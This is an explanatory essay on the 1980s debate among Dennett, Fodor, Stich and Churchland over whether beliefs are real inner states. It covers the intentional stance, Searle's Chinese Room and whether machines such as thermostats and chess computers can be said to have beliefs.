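# Are Beliefs Real Inner States or Tools of Prediction? Dennett, Fodor and Stich on Ascribing Attitudes to People and Machines

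## What was the 1980s dispute over belief and desire about?

People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* gives the example of John, who went to the store because he wanted milk and believed that the store had some. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers of mind argued over whether such explanations are true and, if so, what makes them true. Perhaps John's brain contained two states, one representing the milk at the store and the other the goal of getting it, which together caused him to go. Perhaps the explanation is true simply because John behaves, across many situations, as a sensible person would who wanted milk and believed the store had it. Or perhaps it is false, and beliefs will be dropped from our picture of the world, as the turning sphere of the heavens was.

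Jerry Fodor argued that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour. Daniel Dennett thought that the pattern in John's behaviour was enough for him to count as having them. Paul Churchland argued that beliefs do not exist, and Stephen Stich argued that a scientific psychology might do without them.

### Attitudes, content and folk psychology

Belief and desire are among the mental states that Bertrand Russell named propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that there is milk at the store. John can believe, hope, doubt or fear that there is milk at the store. The proposition is the content of his attitude, and we usually report it with a "that" clause. Because John's belief has this content, it can be true or false, depending on whether the store has milk.

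Philosophers call this directedness intentionality, a medieval term that Franz Brentano revived in the nineteenth century. It has no special connection with intending to do something. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, settled for a rough linguistic test for it. When a sentence reports an attitude, replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false. For example, someone may believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* but not believe that Samuel Clemens did, although they were the same man.

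We predict what people will do from what they believe, even when their beliefs are false. Wimmer and Perner showed this in a 1983 experiment with children, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to the refrigerator while he is away. When asked where Maxi will look, children over five typically choose the cupboard, while children up to about four typically choose the refrigerator. On the standard interpretation, the younger children have at best a poor grasp of what a belief is, though some psychologists think they have the concept and fail the task for other reasons.

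In the 1980s, philosophers widely adopted the name "folk psychology" for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs and desires, though they used the term in different senses. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) treated folk psychology as a theory with laws similar in form to those of physics. A physicist fills the gap in "has a mass of *n* kilograms" with a number, and the laws of motion depend on relations between numbers. For example, a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. We fill the gap in "believes that *p*" with a proposition, and the laws of folk psychology depend on relations between propositions. For example, anyone who believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q*, barring confusion and distraction. Since a theory can be false, treating folk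 psychology as a theory allowed Churchland to argue that it is false.

It is unclear how much everyday prediction relies on such a theory. Suppose John expects Betty to stop at a red light. He may reason that she wants to be safe, that she believes stopping is safest, and that people generally act on their beliefs and desires. Or he may just know that most drivers stop at red lights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Hutto suspects that people usually predict in the second way. If he is right, some of the successes that philosophers credit to folk psychology come from simply knowing what people usually do.

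### Quine's choice, and what came after behaviourism

The parties inherited their problem from the Harvard philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine agreed with Brentano that nobody can define intentional words such as "believes" and "wants" in non-intentional terms. He thought one could conclude either that these words are indispensable and need their own science, independent of the others, or that they have no scientific basis and a science of intention would be empty. Quine chose the second. He held that rival translations of a person's words could fit everything the person is disposed to say, with no further fact to make one of them correct, and he thought the same was true of ascriptions of belief. He would keep these ascriptions in daily life, where he found them practically indispensable, but he thought of them as a kind of acting, in which we imagine ourselves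 in the other person's place and put into words what we would say there.

Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, called Quine's choice a watershed. Fodor refused the choice. He wanted beliefs to have all the content that Brentano had claimed for them and also to be among the causes that natural science studies. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, listed many philosophers who agreed that no real science comes straightforwardly out of talk of belief, including Wilfrid Sellars, Donald Davidson, Hilary Putnam, Richard Rorty, Stich, the Churchlands and himself. Dennett was Fodor's opponent and hardly a neutral historian, but his list helps explain the debate that followed. Dennett, Stich and Churchland started from nearly the same doubt and disagreed about how much of ordinary psychology it undermined.

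Behaviourism, which seemed the natural position for anyone who shared Quine's doubts, was losing support. Fodor, in his 1968 book *Psychological Explanation*, defined a behaviourist as someone who thinks that every mental term in a psychological explanation has a logical connection to some description of behaviour. Attempts to specify that connection are circular. As Dennett observed in 1971, a man's standing under a tree indicates that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and any evidence of what he wants depends in turn on what he believes. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to avoid mental terms and looked for laws connecting stimuli with bodily movements. Dennett answered that Skinner found such laws only because his experimental boxes left the animal one sensible thing to do. In Dennett's example, a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose.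 If we move the bar an inch further away, a law about movements predicts that the mouse will jab at the empty air, but everyone expects it to take a fifth step. (Dennett did not run the experiment; he relied on readers to share this expectation.) Meanwhile, linguists and cognitive psychologists were explaining behaviour by inner states that have no behavioural definition. Fodor added that one can accept inner mental causes without accepting an immaterial soul, which removed a main motive for behaviourism.

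Functionalists, Fodor and Putnam among the first, offered an account of how a purely physical world could contain inner mental states. They defined a mental state by its causal role: what produces it, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states. Different physical things can play the same role, so a human being and a machine could share a mental state. This left open what fixes a belief's content. On a weak version of functionalism, a state's causal role makes it a belief rather than, say, a desire. On a strong version, the role also fixes the belief's content, for example that the store has milk rather than that the bank is open. Fodor accepted only the weak version in *Psychosemantics* (1987), whereas Dennett had argued since 1969 that content depends on function. Fodor therefore looked for another source of content in causal links between inner representations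 and the things in the world they stand for.

### Four questions that came bundled together

"Are beliefs real?" is at least four questions: whether belief reports are ever true, whether they name inner causes of behaviour, whether those causes are structured like sentences, and whether a finished science will keep the categories of belief and desire. Answering yes to one does not commit anyone to answering yes to the others.

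One question was whether belief reports are true. Churchland flatly denied it, since he thought folk psychology was radically false and expected neuroscience to replace it and do away with beliefs. Dennett at first set the question aside. In 1971 he wrote that we can predict a chess computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that the predictions are the same if we call these "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" instead. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a more committed view and compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful in physics even though nobody can find one by taking an object apart. If beliefs are like that, John can truly believe that there is milk at the store even if no separate part of his brain is that belief.

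Fodor's intentional realism required more than that reports of beliefs and desires be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it as two core claims. The states that explain behaviour are about things, so we can assess them as true or false, and they figure in genuine causal explanations. Fodor defended this view by pointing to how well folk psychology works. In his example, a stranger telephones from Arizona to invite him to lecture, he accepts and names a flight, and several days later they meet at the airport. Fodor thought few sciences could match this success.

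Dennett agreed that ascribing beliefs and desires lets us predict what people do, but denied that this success reveals anything about what is inside them. If you ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, he wrote in *Intentional Systems*, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. The prediction would hold just as well for Martians we could talk to, so its success cannot support any particular account of how the respondents work inside. This seems right for arithmetic, where being rational is nearly enough to determine the answer, but less clearly right for John. We can't infer from rationality alone that he wants milk today, and a realist can fairly ask what it is about John that makes him want it.

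A further doubt about inner causes was whether a state's content plays any part in what the state causes. Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, called it a dogma of the period that attitudes have their causal powers because of what they mean. One could accept that some state in John's head caused him to walk to the store, and that this state was about milk, and still wonder whether its being about milk helped cause the walk.

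Inner causes need not look like sentences either. In 1980 Fodor described a "thoroughly modern mentalist" who reasons that to think Marvin is melancholy is to represent him as melancholy, and that one can do this only by standing in some relation to a representation with that content. This reasoning allows the representation to take any form. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued for the additional claim that we think in an inner system of symbols with parts and grammar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists maps and images as alternatives that his critics have proposed. Fodor put the arguments for inner sentences in an appendix to *Psychosemantics*, and Dennett agreed with that placement, since they are independent of the main case for realism. Stich's syntactic theory of mind, from 1983, separated the issues differently, keeping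 inner states with a form and a causal role but dropping their content from psychology.

Churchland sorted the traditional positions on mind and body by what their holders expect to happen to categories such as belief and desire when neuroscience is complete. Identity theorists expect each kind of mental state to turn out to be a kind of brain state, so that folk psychology reduces smoothly to neuroscience. Dualists expect no reduction, because they think the mind is not physical. Functionalists also expect none, because many kinds of material can have the same organisation. Eliminativists expect folk psychology to prove too confused to survive.

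Fodor expected a mature psychology to posit states with content and causal powers, but he allowed that the everyday category of belief might be too vague for science. In 1971, Dennett called intentional explanation "vacuous as psychology" because it presupposes the rationality that psychologists have to explain. He still thought it legitimate in game theory and economics, where the goal isn't to explain how people come to be rational.

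The table gives each man's position in rough form. Stich's row describes his 1983 book, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*.

| | Are belief reports true? | Do they name inner causes? | Are the causes sentence-like? | Will science keep the categories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Yes | Yes | Yes | In essentials, though perhaps not "belief" itself |
| Dennett | Yes, where they predict behaviour reliably | Not belief by belief | Not in general | Not as the foundation of psychology |
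| Stich | In doubt | Inner causes exist, but content is a poor way to sort them | They have a syntax | Probably not |
| Churchland | No | No | No | No |

The usual labels for these rows are less reliable than the rows themselves. In 1991, Dennett called his view "mild realism" in *Real Patterns* and counted it among "behavioristic" theories in *Granny's Campaign*. Rorty has also been classified in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* lists him among the founders of that doctrine, while Dennett gave him a separate position between mild realism and Churchland's view, as someone who thinks the pattern of belief is only in the eye of the beholder. "Realist" is the least reliable label, because Fodor reserved it, with a capital R, for people who accept inner causes with determinate content, and Dennett did not restrict it that way.

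### From "Intentional Systems" to "Real Patterns"

- 1971: Dennett introduces the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. His main example is a chess computer.
- 1975: Fodor publishes *The Language of Thought*.
- 1980: Fodor, in "Methodological Solipsism", argues that psychologists should treat mental processes as responding only to the form of inner representations.
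- 1981: Churchland makes the case for eliminating the propositional attitudes. Dennett publishes "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology", in which he likens beliefs to centres of gravity.
- 1983: Stich proposes the syntactic theory of mind.
- 1987: Fodor's *Psychosemantics* and Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* appear in the same year, both from MIT Press.
- 1988: The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* publishes critics' commentaries on *The Intentional Stance*. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attack connectionism, the programme of modelling thought with networks of simple, neuron-like units.
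- 1991: Dennett answers the charge that there is no room between believing in beliefs and denying them, and arranges the rival views by strength, from Fodor's "industrial-strength" realism down to Churchland's denial.

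## What does Dennett's intentional stance claim, and is it instrumentalism?

Dennett's account of belief began with the problem of predicting a computer opponent's next move in chess. In 1971 he described three strategies for doing this, which he called the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance.

### One chess computer, three stances

From the physical stance, you predict the move using the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. You would trace the energy of your keystrokes through the circuits until the machine typed its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle, but the calculation has too many variables for anyone to carry out. People take the physical stance towards computers mainly when something has gone wrong. If flood water has got into the machine, for example, knowing the program no longer helps, and you have to think about water and electricity.

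From the design stance, you ignore what the machine is made of and assume that its parts work as designed. If you have the program, you can predict its move by following the instructions yourself. You can make such predictions at several levels of detail, treating the parts as transistors and switches, as multipliers and dividers, or as larger units that generate strategies and test their consequences. We take the design stance whenever we trust an alarm clock to ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions fail when a machine breaks down.

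By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to view from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance and predict that the computer would make the most rational move. Which move is most rational depends on the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules, and its information about the position and perhaps about the opponent's weaknesses. This strategy assumes that the computer is well designed as well as working, so a flaw in the program can make the prediction wrong even when every part works. The strategy also seldom picks out a single move. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) estimated that a typical position allows very many legal moves but only about half a dozen worth considering, and the intentional stance narrows the choice to those.

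The same person can use all three stances on the same machine without contradiction, one to play against it, another to redesign it and the third to repair it. In 1971 Dennett treated the choice between them as purely practical.

He also thought it a small step from ascribing information to the chess computer to ascribing beliefs to it, because the computer has to possess the information in a sense that affects its choice of move. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses the information in it only in a weaker sense, since he can't use it to decide anything.

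### Working out what something believes

To use the intentional stance, we need some way of deciding which beliefs and desires to ascribe. In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology", also from 1981, Dennett gave three rough rules. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a paper that first appeared in 1981, quotes them before criticising the theory. In paraphrase, they are:

1. A system has the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it.
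2. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the most practicable ways of meeting them.
3. It does what it would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires to do.

Dennett gave the example of a mouse that can see a cat at a hole on its left and cheese at a hole on its right. By the first rule, the mouse believes that there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right, since it can see both and both matter to it. By the second, it wants to eat and to stay out of danger, so it wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat. By the third, it will go right. Dennett pointed out that we can predict this without knowing anything about the mouse's training or about maze experiments.

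For people, Dennett made the first rule more specific. We should ascribe to a person all the truths relevant to her interests that her experience has made available. Someone who walks into a room doesn't usually come to know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, although she could easily find it. The rule ascribes slightly too much, because people forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs. Dennett thought that a false belief always needs a special explanation, consisting mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it.

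Dennett concluded that most of what anyone believes is true. He guessed that fewer than one in ten of a person's beliefs would be exceptions, though he doubted that there was any agreed way to count them. Even if the Greek philosopher Democritus's whole theory of physics was false, most of his beliefs could still be true, because he had vastly more beliefs about everyday matters, such as which house he lived in and what to look for in a good pair of sandals, than about physics.

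Language complicates how we ascribe desires. Nobody could tell from a man's behaviour alone that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but he can say so. Dennett argued that we often have to say something more exact than what we had in mind. He imagined a customer who asks for baked beans and a waiter who replies, "Yes sir. How many?" We would find the question absurd, but Dennett thought we answer similar questions all the time, about our beliefs as well as our desires. Because we often put our attitudes into exact words, we can come to think of them as sentences stored in the head. Dennett regarded the attitudes we have put into words as special cases and a poor guide to the rest.

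### The strong thesis of "True Believers"

In 1971 Dennett presented the intentional stance as a method of prediction and set aside whether a chess computer really has beliefs. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he made the much stronger claim that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, for a person to believe that *p* is simply for the most predictive interpretation of her as a rational agent to include that belief. If the interpretation that best predicts John's behaviour includes the belief that the store has milk, then he believes it, and there is no further question about whether he really does.

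Dennett placed his thesis between two familiar pictures of belief. In the first, having a belief is like having a virus, so examining a person's insides could in principle settle whether they have it. The second treats having a belief as more like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on what we are interested in. Dennett thought that belief is objective, as in the first picture, but that we can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by seeing how well the stance predicts.

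The thesis makes it an empirical question which things have beliefs. Dennett compared the intentional stance with astrology. If astrologers could reliably predict some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems", and we would want to know what about them made astrology work. As far as anyone knows, there are no such people, but there are plenty of intentional systems, including human beings and most other mammals. The stance also has to give us predictions we didn't already have. This rules out a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, but Dennett was willing to count even a thermostat as the most minimal case of an intentional system.

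The intentional stance yields many predictions about people, although few are exact. We can't use it to predict which words a politician will use in a speech. But if the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, we could predict much of what would follow, even though nothing like it has ever happened. The President would meet his Cabinet, the Secretary would be suspended during an investigation, reporters would write about it, and readers would send letters about the news stories. Dennett doubted that any practical extension of physics or biology could predict these events, however they were described.

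### Mary, Ruth and Sally

If predictability is enough for belief, two things with very different insides can have the same beliefs. Dennett illustrated this in *Brainstorms* (1978) with a woman called Mary and two robots, Ruth and Sally, and Stich used the example to explain the theory. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's as closely as you like, so in effect she runs the same program on different hardware. Sally runs a different program that produces the same actions in the same situations. She is not a very good psychological model of Mary, since she may take longer to respond or make different errors. But if we describe actions in the ordinary way, as buying milk or answering a question, ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to the robots predicts Sally's actions as well as Ruth's.

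For Dennett, someone who ascribes a belief to Mary is committed only to there being some mechanism that produces her behaviour, not to any claim about her program. To find out whether Mary's mind works like Ruth's or like Sally's, a psychologist would have to study the delays and errors that the intentional stance ignores.

Stich thought that Dennett had a moral reason for wanting this result. Dennett held that people can be responsible for what they do only if they have beliefs and desires. If believing that snow is white were being in a particular kind of brain state, and neuroscientists found no such state common to everyone who seems to believe it, we would have to conclude that there is no such thing as believing that snow is white. We might have to conclude the same if beliefs were states of a program and people turned out to run different programs. On Dennett's theory people would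 still have beliefs after either discovery, because they would be as predictable as before.

### The super-physicists from Mars

A natural worry is that the intentional stance makes belief depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer who completely understands a thermostat does not need to think of it as wanting anything. Robert Nozick suggested that there could be Martians who understand us as completely as the engineer understands the thermostat. They know the position of every particle on Wall Street and can work out, days in advance, what ink marks will appear as the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to treat anyone as having beliefs. If we are believers only for observers who need the intentional stance, then we are not believers for the Martians.

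Dennett admitted that he had sometimes written as if he accepted this conclusion, but he rejected it in *True Believers*. He now said that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed if we did is an objective fact, which the Martians would miss.

In Dennett's main example, Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have gone on the same. If the Martians don't see that all these movements are ways of placing the same order, they have missed something about the market. Similarly, you don't understand an internal combustion engine unless you realise that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

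Dennett then imagined a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen at Mrs Gardner's house. They hear her side of a telephone call, in which she learns that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating many things, including that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. He has no idea how the human did it with so little information.

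Dennett himself pointed out a flaw in the story. If the Martian makes a bet with the human, he is treating the human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. Dennett replied that the Martians might fail to recognise us as intentional systems, but that beings who observe, predict and communicate must at least think of themselves as such. An audience member in Oxford objected that the Martian could use physics to predict the human's answer too, and so would not be surprised. Dennett accepted this, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that such a poorly informed piece of machinery had produced a true sentence.

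I think a sceptic could fairly say that the contest on its own shows only how much a creature with limited powers of calculation gains from the intentional stance, not that beliefs are more than useful. The stockbroker example is better evidence that they are.

The market would have responded in the same way to a different set of finger movements, and this is true whether or not anyone finds it convenient to know. A Martian could calculate the result of each variation separately and be right every time, but he would have no explanation of why the results agree. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), likewise held that an intentional view of behaviour reveals a unity in it that a physiological view misses.

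Fodor could accept all of this and say that people's behaviour forms such a pattern because beliefs inside them cause it. Dennett answered that this conflates two empirical claims: that there is a real pattern in behaviour, and that a matching pattern in the brain produces it. He thought the evidence put the pattern in behaviour beyond doubt. He also expected some loose version of the language of thought hypothesis to prove correct, because he couldn't see how else a finite brain could cope with so many possible situations. So in 1981 he and Fodor agreed more about what is probably in the head than their reputations suggest. They disagreed about whether people would still have beliefs if the hypothesis turned out false.

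They would also disagree about someone who is deceiving himself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs. A strong realist thinks such a person has some definite set of beliefs, even if the intentional stance can't reveal it. On what Dennett called his "milder sort of realism", there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. If two interpretations predicted his behaviour about equally well, and better than any others, nothing further would make one of them correct.

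### Abstracta, illata and the three kinds of psychology

In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology", Dennett classed the beliefs and desires of an intentional system as abstracta rather than illata, a distinction he borrowed from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. Illata are entities that a theory posits as concrete things with effects, such as electrons, while abstracta are entities that we define in order to calculate, such as centres of gravity.

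Abstracta are easy to invent, and most are useless. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett defined his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. He gave it the same metaphysical status as a centre of gravity, though only the centre of gravity is useful to physicists. Since calling beliefs abstracta gives no reason to take them seriously, Dennett had to find that reason in the predictions they make possible.

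Dennett argued for classing beliefs as abstracta with an example. Jacques shoots Pierre dead in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests Jacques on the spot, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four men believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square. Dennett thought they were unlikely to share any single inner state, because they learned of the murder in such different ways and it matters to them so differently. Stich agreed that they probably don't, but denied that this makes beliefs abstracta. On his account, to say that Boris believes something is to say that he is in an inner state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it ourselves. So Jacques and Boris can both have the belief as long as their states are similar enough for the purposes of the conversation. This seems a good reply, because the example only counts against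 the idea that everyone with the same belief is in exactly the same inner state. Each man's belief could still be some state inside him.

Dennett admitted that the everyday notion of belief lies between the two categories, and he proposed dividing its role between two theories. Intentional system theory would deal with the abstracta, as a general account of what a rational agent ought to believe, want and do, similar to decision theory and game theory. Sub-personal cognitive psychology would deal with the inner machinery. For the chess computer, intentional system theory would specify which moves are rational in a given position, and sub-personal psychology would explain how the program finds one. Together with folk psychology, these make up the three kinds of the title. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, describes the plan as a reduction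 in two stages, from folk psychology to intentional system theory and from there to sub-personal psychology. Dennett had already drawn the underlying distinction in 1969, when he separated the level of people and their activities from the "sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system", as quoted by Hornsby (2000) in *Personal and sub-personal*.

Dennett compared the first stage with a proposal by the logician Alonzo Church. Mathematicians had an informal idea of an effective procedure, roughly one that a person can follow mechanically. Church proposed to identify it with a precise notion, equivalent to what a Turing machine can compute. Nobody can prove that an informal idea matches a formal one, but mathematicians generally accept the proposal. Dennett hoped to replace the everyday notion of belief with a precise one in the same way. As Stich observed, the match is much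 looser here, and Dennett claimed only to preserve the parts of folk psychology "worth caring about".

### How the label changed

Dennett's descriptions of his view varied. In *Brainstorms* he treated beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting and explaining action. In the same book he promised to make everyday mental notions legitimate and, about a page later, to legislate beliefs and pains out of existence. Stich complained about this but found a consistent reading, on which Dennett replaces the messy everyday notions with cleaner successors. In "Three Kinds" Dennett called folk psychology "instrumentalistic", while in *True Believers*, published the same year, he called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon. By 1987, in *The Intentional Stance*, he considered his choice of the word "instrumentalism" a tactical error and said that he had always been a realist of a sort.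 The label persisted, and Lycan (1988) titled his commentary on the book *Dennett's instrumentalism*.

Whether Dennett was an instrumentalist depends on what the term means. If it means holding that ascribing beliefs is a way of predicting behaviour and need not name inner states, he was one throughout. But instrumentalists about a scientific theory usually add that the theory need only be useful, not true. From 1981 Dennett held that ascriptions of belief can be true, so in this sense he was not an instrumentalist. Even the word "fiction" need not imply that something is unreal. In *Artifactual selves*, a much later essay about the self, Dennett (2016) explained that a theorist's fiction, such as the Equator, is an abstraction and not an illusion.

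That essay was a reply to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who had criticised his account of belief many years earlier. In *Instrumental Intentionality* (1988), Baker noted that many physicalists, who think that everything is physical, hold that either beliefs and desires are scientifically respectable or every ascription of them is false. Dennett seemed to offer a third option. Baker argued that it fails because his official theory conflicts with how he treats its key concepts. She allowed that he might have since changed his mind on some points, as *The Intentional Stance* had just come out.

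An example Stich had already discussed shows how such a conflict can arise. In a 1980 reply to Stich, Dennett said that almost no discovery in psychology could show that people lack beliefs, but he allowed for some science-fiction exceptions, such as finding out that certain "people" are organic puppets that Martians operate by remote control. Stich asked why this should matter on Dennett's theory. The puppets' behaviour is as predictable as ever, so they should still count as believers. Dennett could perhaps answer that the beliefs belong to the Martians, who are the real source of the behaviour. But he would then have to consider what produces the behaviour, which his official theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

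## Does a thermostat have beliefs?

Dennett's definition seems to count far too many things as believers. He applied the intentional stance to clams, which keep their shells shut while they "believe" there is danger, and to apple trees, some of which are more cautious than others about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett conceded that these examples were a mixed collection and that some were metaphor or outright fraud. But he refused to separate the things that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as if they did. He thought the sorting would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision, and he preferred to start from the fact that the stance works on all of these things, at least a little.

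If the intentional stance worked on everything, it could not distinguish believers from other things. Dennett considered a lectern. We could predict that it will stay put by treating it as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett did not count it as a believer, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

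This reason has a weakness, since it depends on what we already know. An engineer knows in advance what a thermostat will do, so to her it is much like the lectern, and Dennett did not want belief to depend on who is observing. A better reason might be that the lectern does the same thing whatever happens around it, so it has no varied behaviour for beliefs to explain. A thermostat at least behaves differently in cold and warm rooms. Dennett counted it as a believer, but only barely. His definition requires the stance to predict a system's behaviour "voluminously" as well as reliably, and a device that turns a boiler on and off has little behaviour to predict.

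### Filling in the blanks

Dennett began by granting the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, that the boiler is on, and that if it wants the room warmer it should turn on the boiler. He then took most of this back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The most we can say is that it believes that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. We can read A as the room, F as warm and K as turning on the boiler. But with different connections the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing inside it makes one reading more correct than the others, so its "belief" is about this boiler only because someone connected it to this boiler.

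Dennett then imagined giving the device an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also had it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. A state that once only closed a switch can now follow from what the device sees or what people tell it, and can serve as a premise when it decides how much fuel to buy.

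Each addition rules out some ways of filling in the blanks. If the A were a water tank and F meant "full", neither shivering people nor the date would be evidence of whether the A was F. In logical terms, the device's inner states embody a formal system, and fewer models fit that system equally well as it gets richer. Dennett thought that eventually only one interpretation would be left in practice, though never in principle. He borrowed a comparison with codebreaking from the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions.

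The improved device is also harder to move to another job. If you take an ordinary thermostat off a boiler and connect it to a tank, its inner states will carry on as before, but the improved one's sensors will detect the change and put it into a different state. Dennett thought that this close fit between a system's organisation and its surroundings is what we mean when we say that an organism represents its environment. In his view, if the intentional stance works on something, we then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations, and they count as representations because of their role in regulating its behaviour. Many philosophers would instead look for inner representations first and then ascribe beliefs to whatever has them.

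Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat becomes something that really represents the world. In his view, thermostats, household robots and people differ only in degree, though by so much that knowing how a thermostat works tells us very little about how a person does. But a series of small steps from thermostat to person does not by itself show that the thermostat has beliefs to some small degree. We could turn a bald man into a hairy one a single hair at a time, and he would still have been bald when we began. Dennett's series gives a good reason to expect any boundary to be blurred, but it leaves open whether the thermostat falls outside that boundary.

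### Are the thermostat's beliefs really ours?

The best-known attack on the idea that thermostats have beliefs is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to McCarthy's 1979 claim that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He asked readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for a hunk of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which might be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He openly offered no argument that the thermostat lacks such beliefs, but took this as one of the facts from which the study of the mind begins, so that any theory that implies otherwise is false. He also thought such a theory would be useless, because a science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

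In his reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied that he had found minds everywhere. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it. He thought thermostats sometimes qualify, but telephones and light switches do not. We can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and she will understand what is going to happen. McCarthy compared the thermostat with the numbers 0 and 1, which we include in our number system even though we would not need one just to deal with sets that have one member or none.

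Dennett could give a similar answer to Searle's list of nervous and superstitious beliefs. The list shows how little a thermostat has in common with us, which Dennett never denied.

Searle explained that we talk about machines in this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to describe them as if they had purposes too. For example, we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle understood German only partially, and less well than English, but he thought that an adding machine understands nothing.

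On this view, we have intentionality of our own and lend it to our machines. Dennett denied that our intentionality is any more original than theirs. He compared the idea of original intentionality to Aristotle's doctrine that God is the Unmoved Mover, and said he had never believed in "Unmeant Meaners". He thought we owe our purposes to natural selection, rather as a thermostat owes its purpose to its designers. Bennett, who otherwise sided with Dennett, doubted that belief depends on evolution in this way, because people ascribed beliefs for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. Searle and Dennett were still arguing in 1988, when Searle contributed a commentary on *The Intentional Stance*.

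Another argument in Searle's paper bears more directly on the improved thermostat. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols and English rules for matching them by shape. By following the rules, he could write answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Some researchers at Yale suggested that a computer would understand if it were inside a robot that could see and move about. Searle replied that we could put him inside the robot instead. Some of the symbols he received would come from its camera, and some of those he handed out would move its arms, but he would know none of this and would still only be matching shapes. If he is right, adding senses and abilities to a thermostat that runs on a program would not make it understand anything.

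But Dennett's claim is about the whole device, and the man is only one part of it. Searle denied that the man and the robot together understand anything either. He allowed that we would find it irresistible to ascribe intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, but he thought we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. For Dennett, however, someone who stops seeing a pattern in the robot's behaviour because they have learned how it works makes the same mistake as the Martians on Wall Street.

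### When beliefs have something to explain

Bennett wanted Dennett to give up the claim that thermostats have beliefs without adopting Searle's position. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he asked why we should ever explain an animal's behavior by its beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. He answered with the unity condition, under which we should do so only where beliefs and desires unite episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

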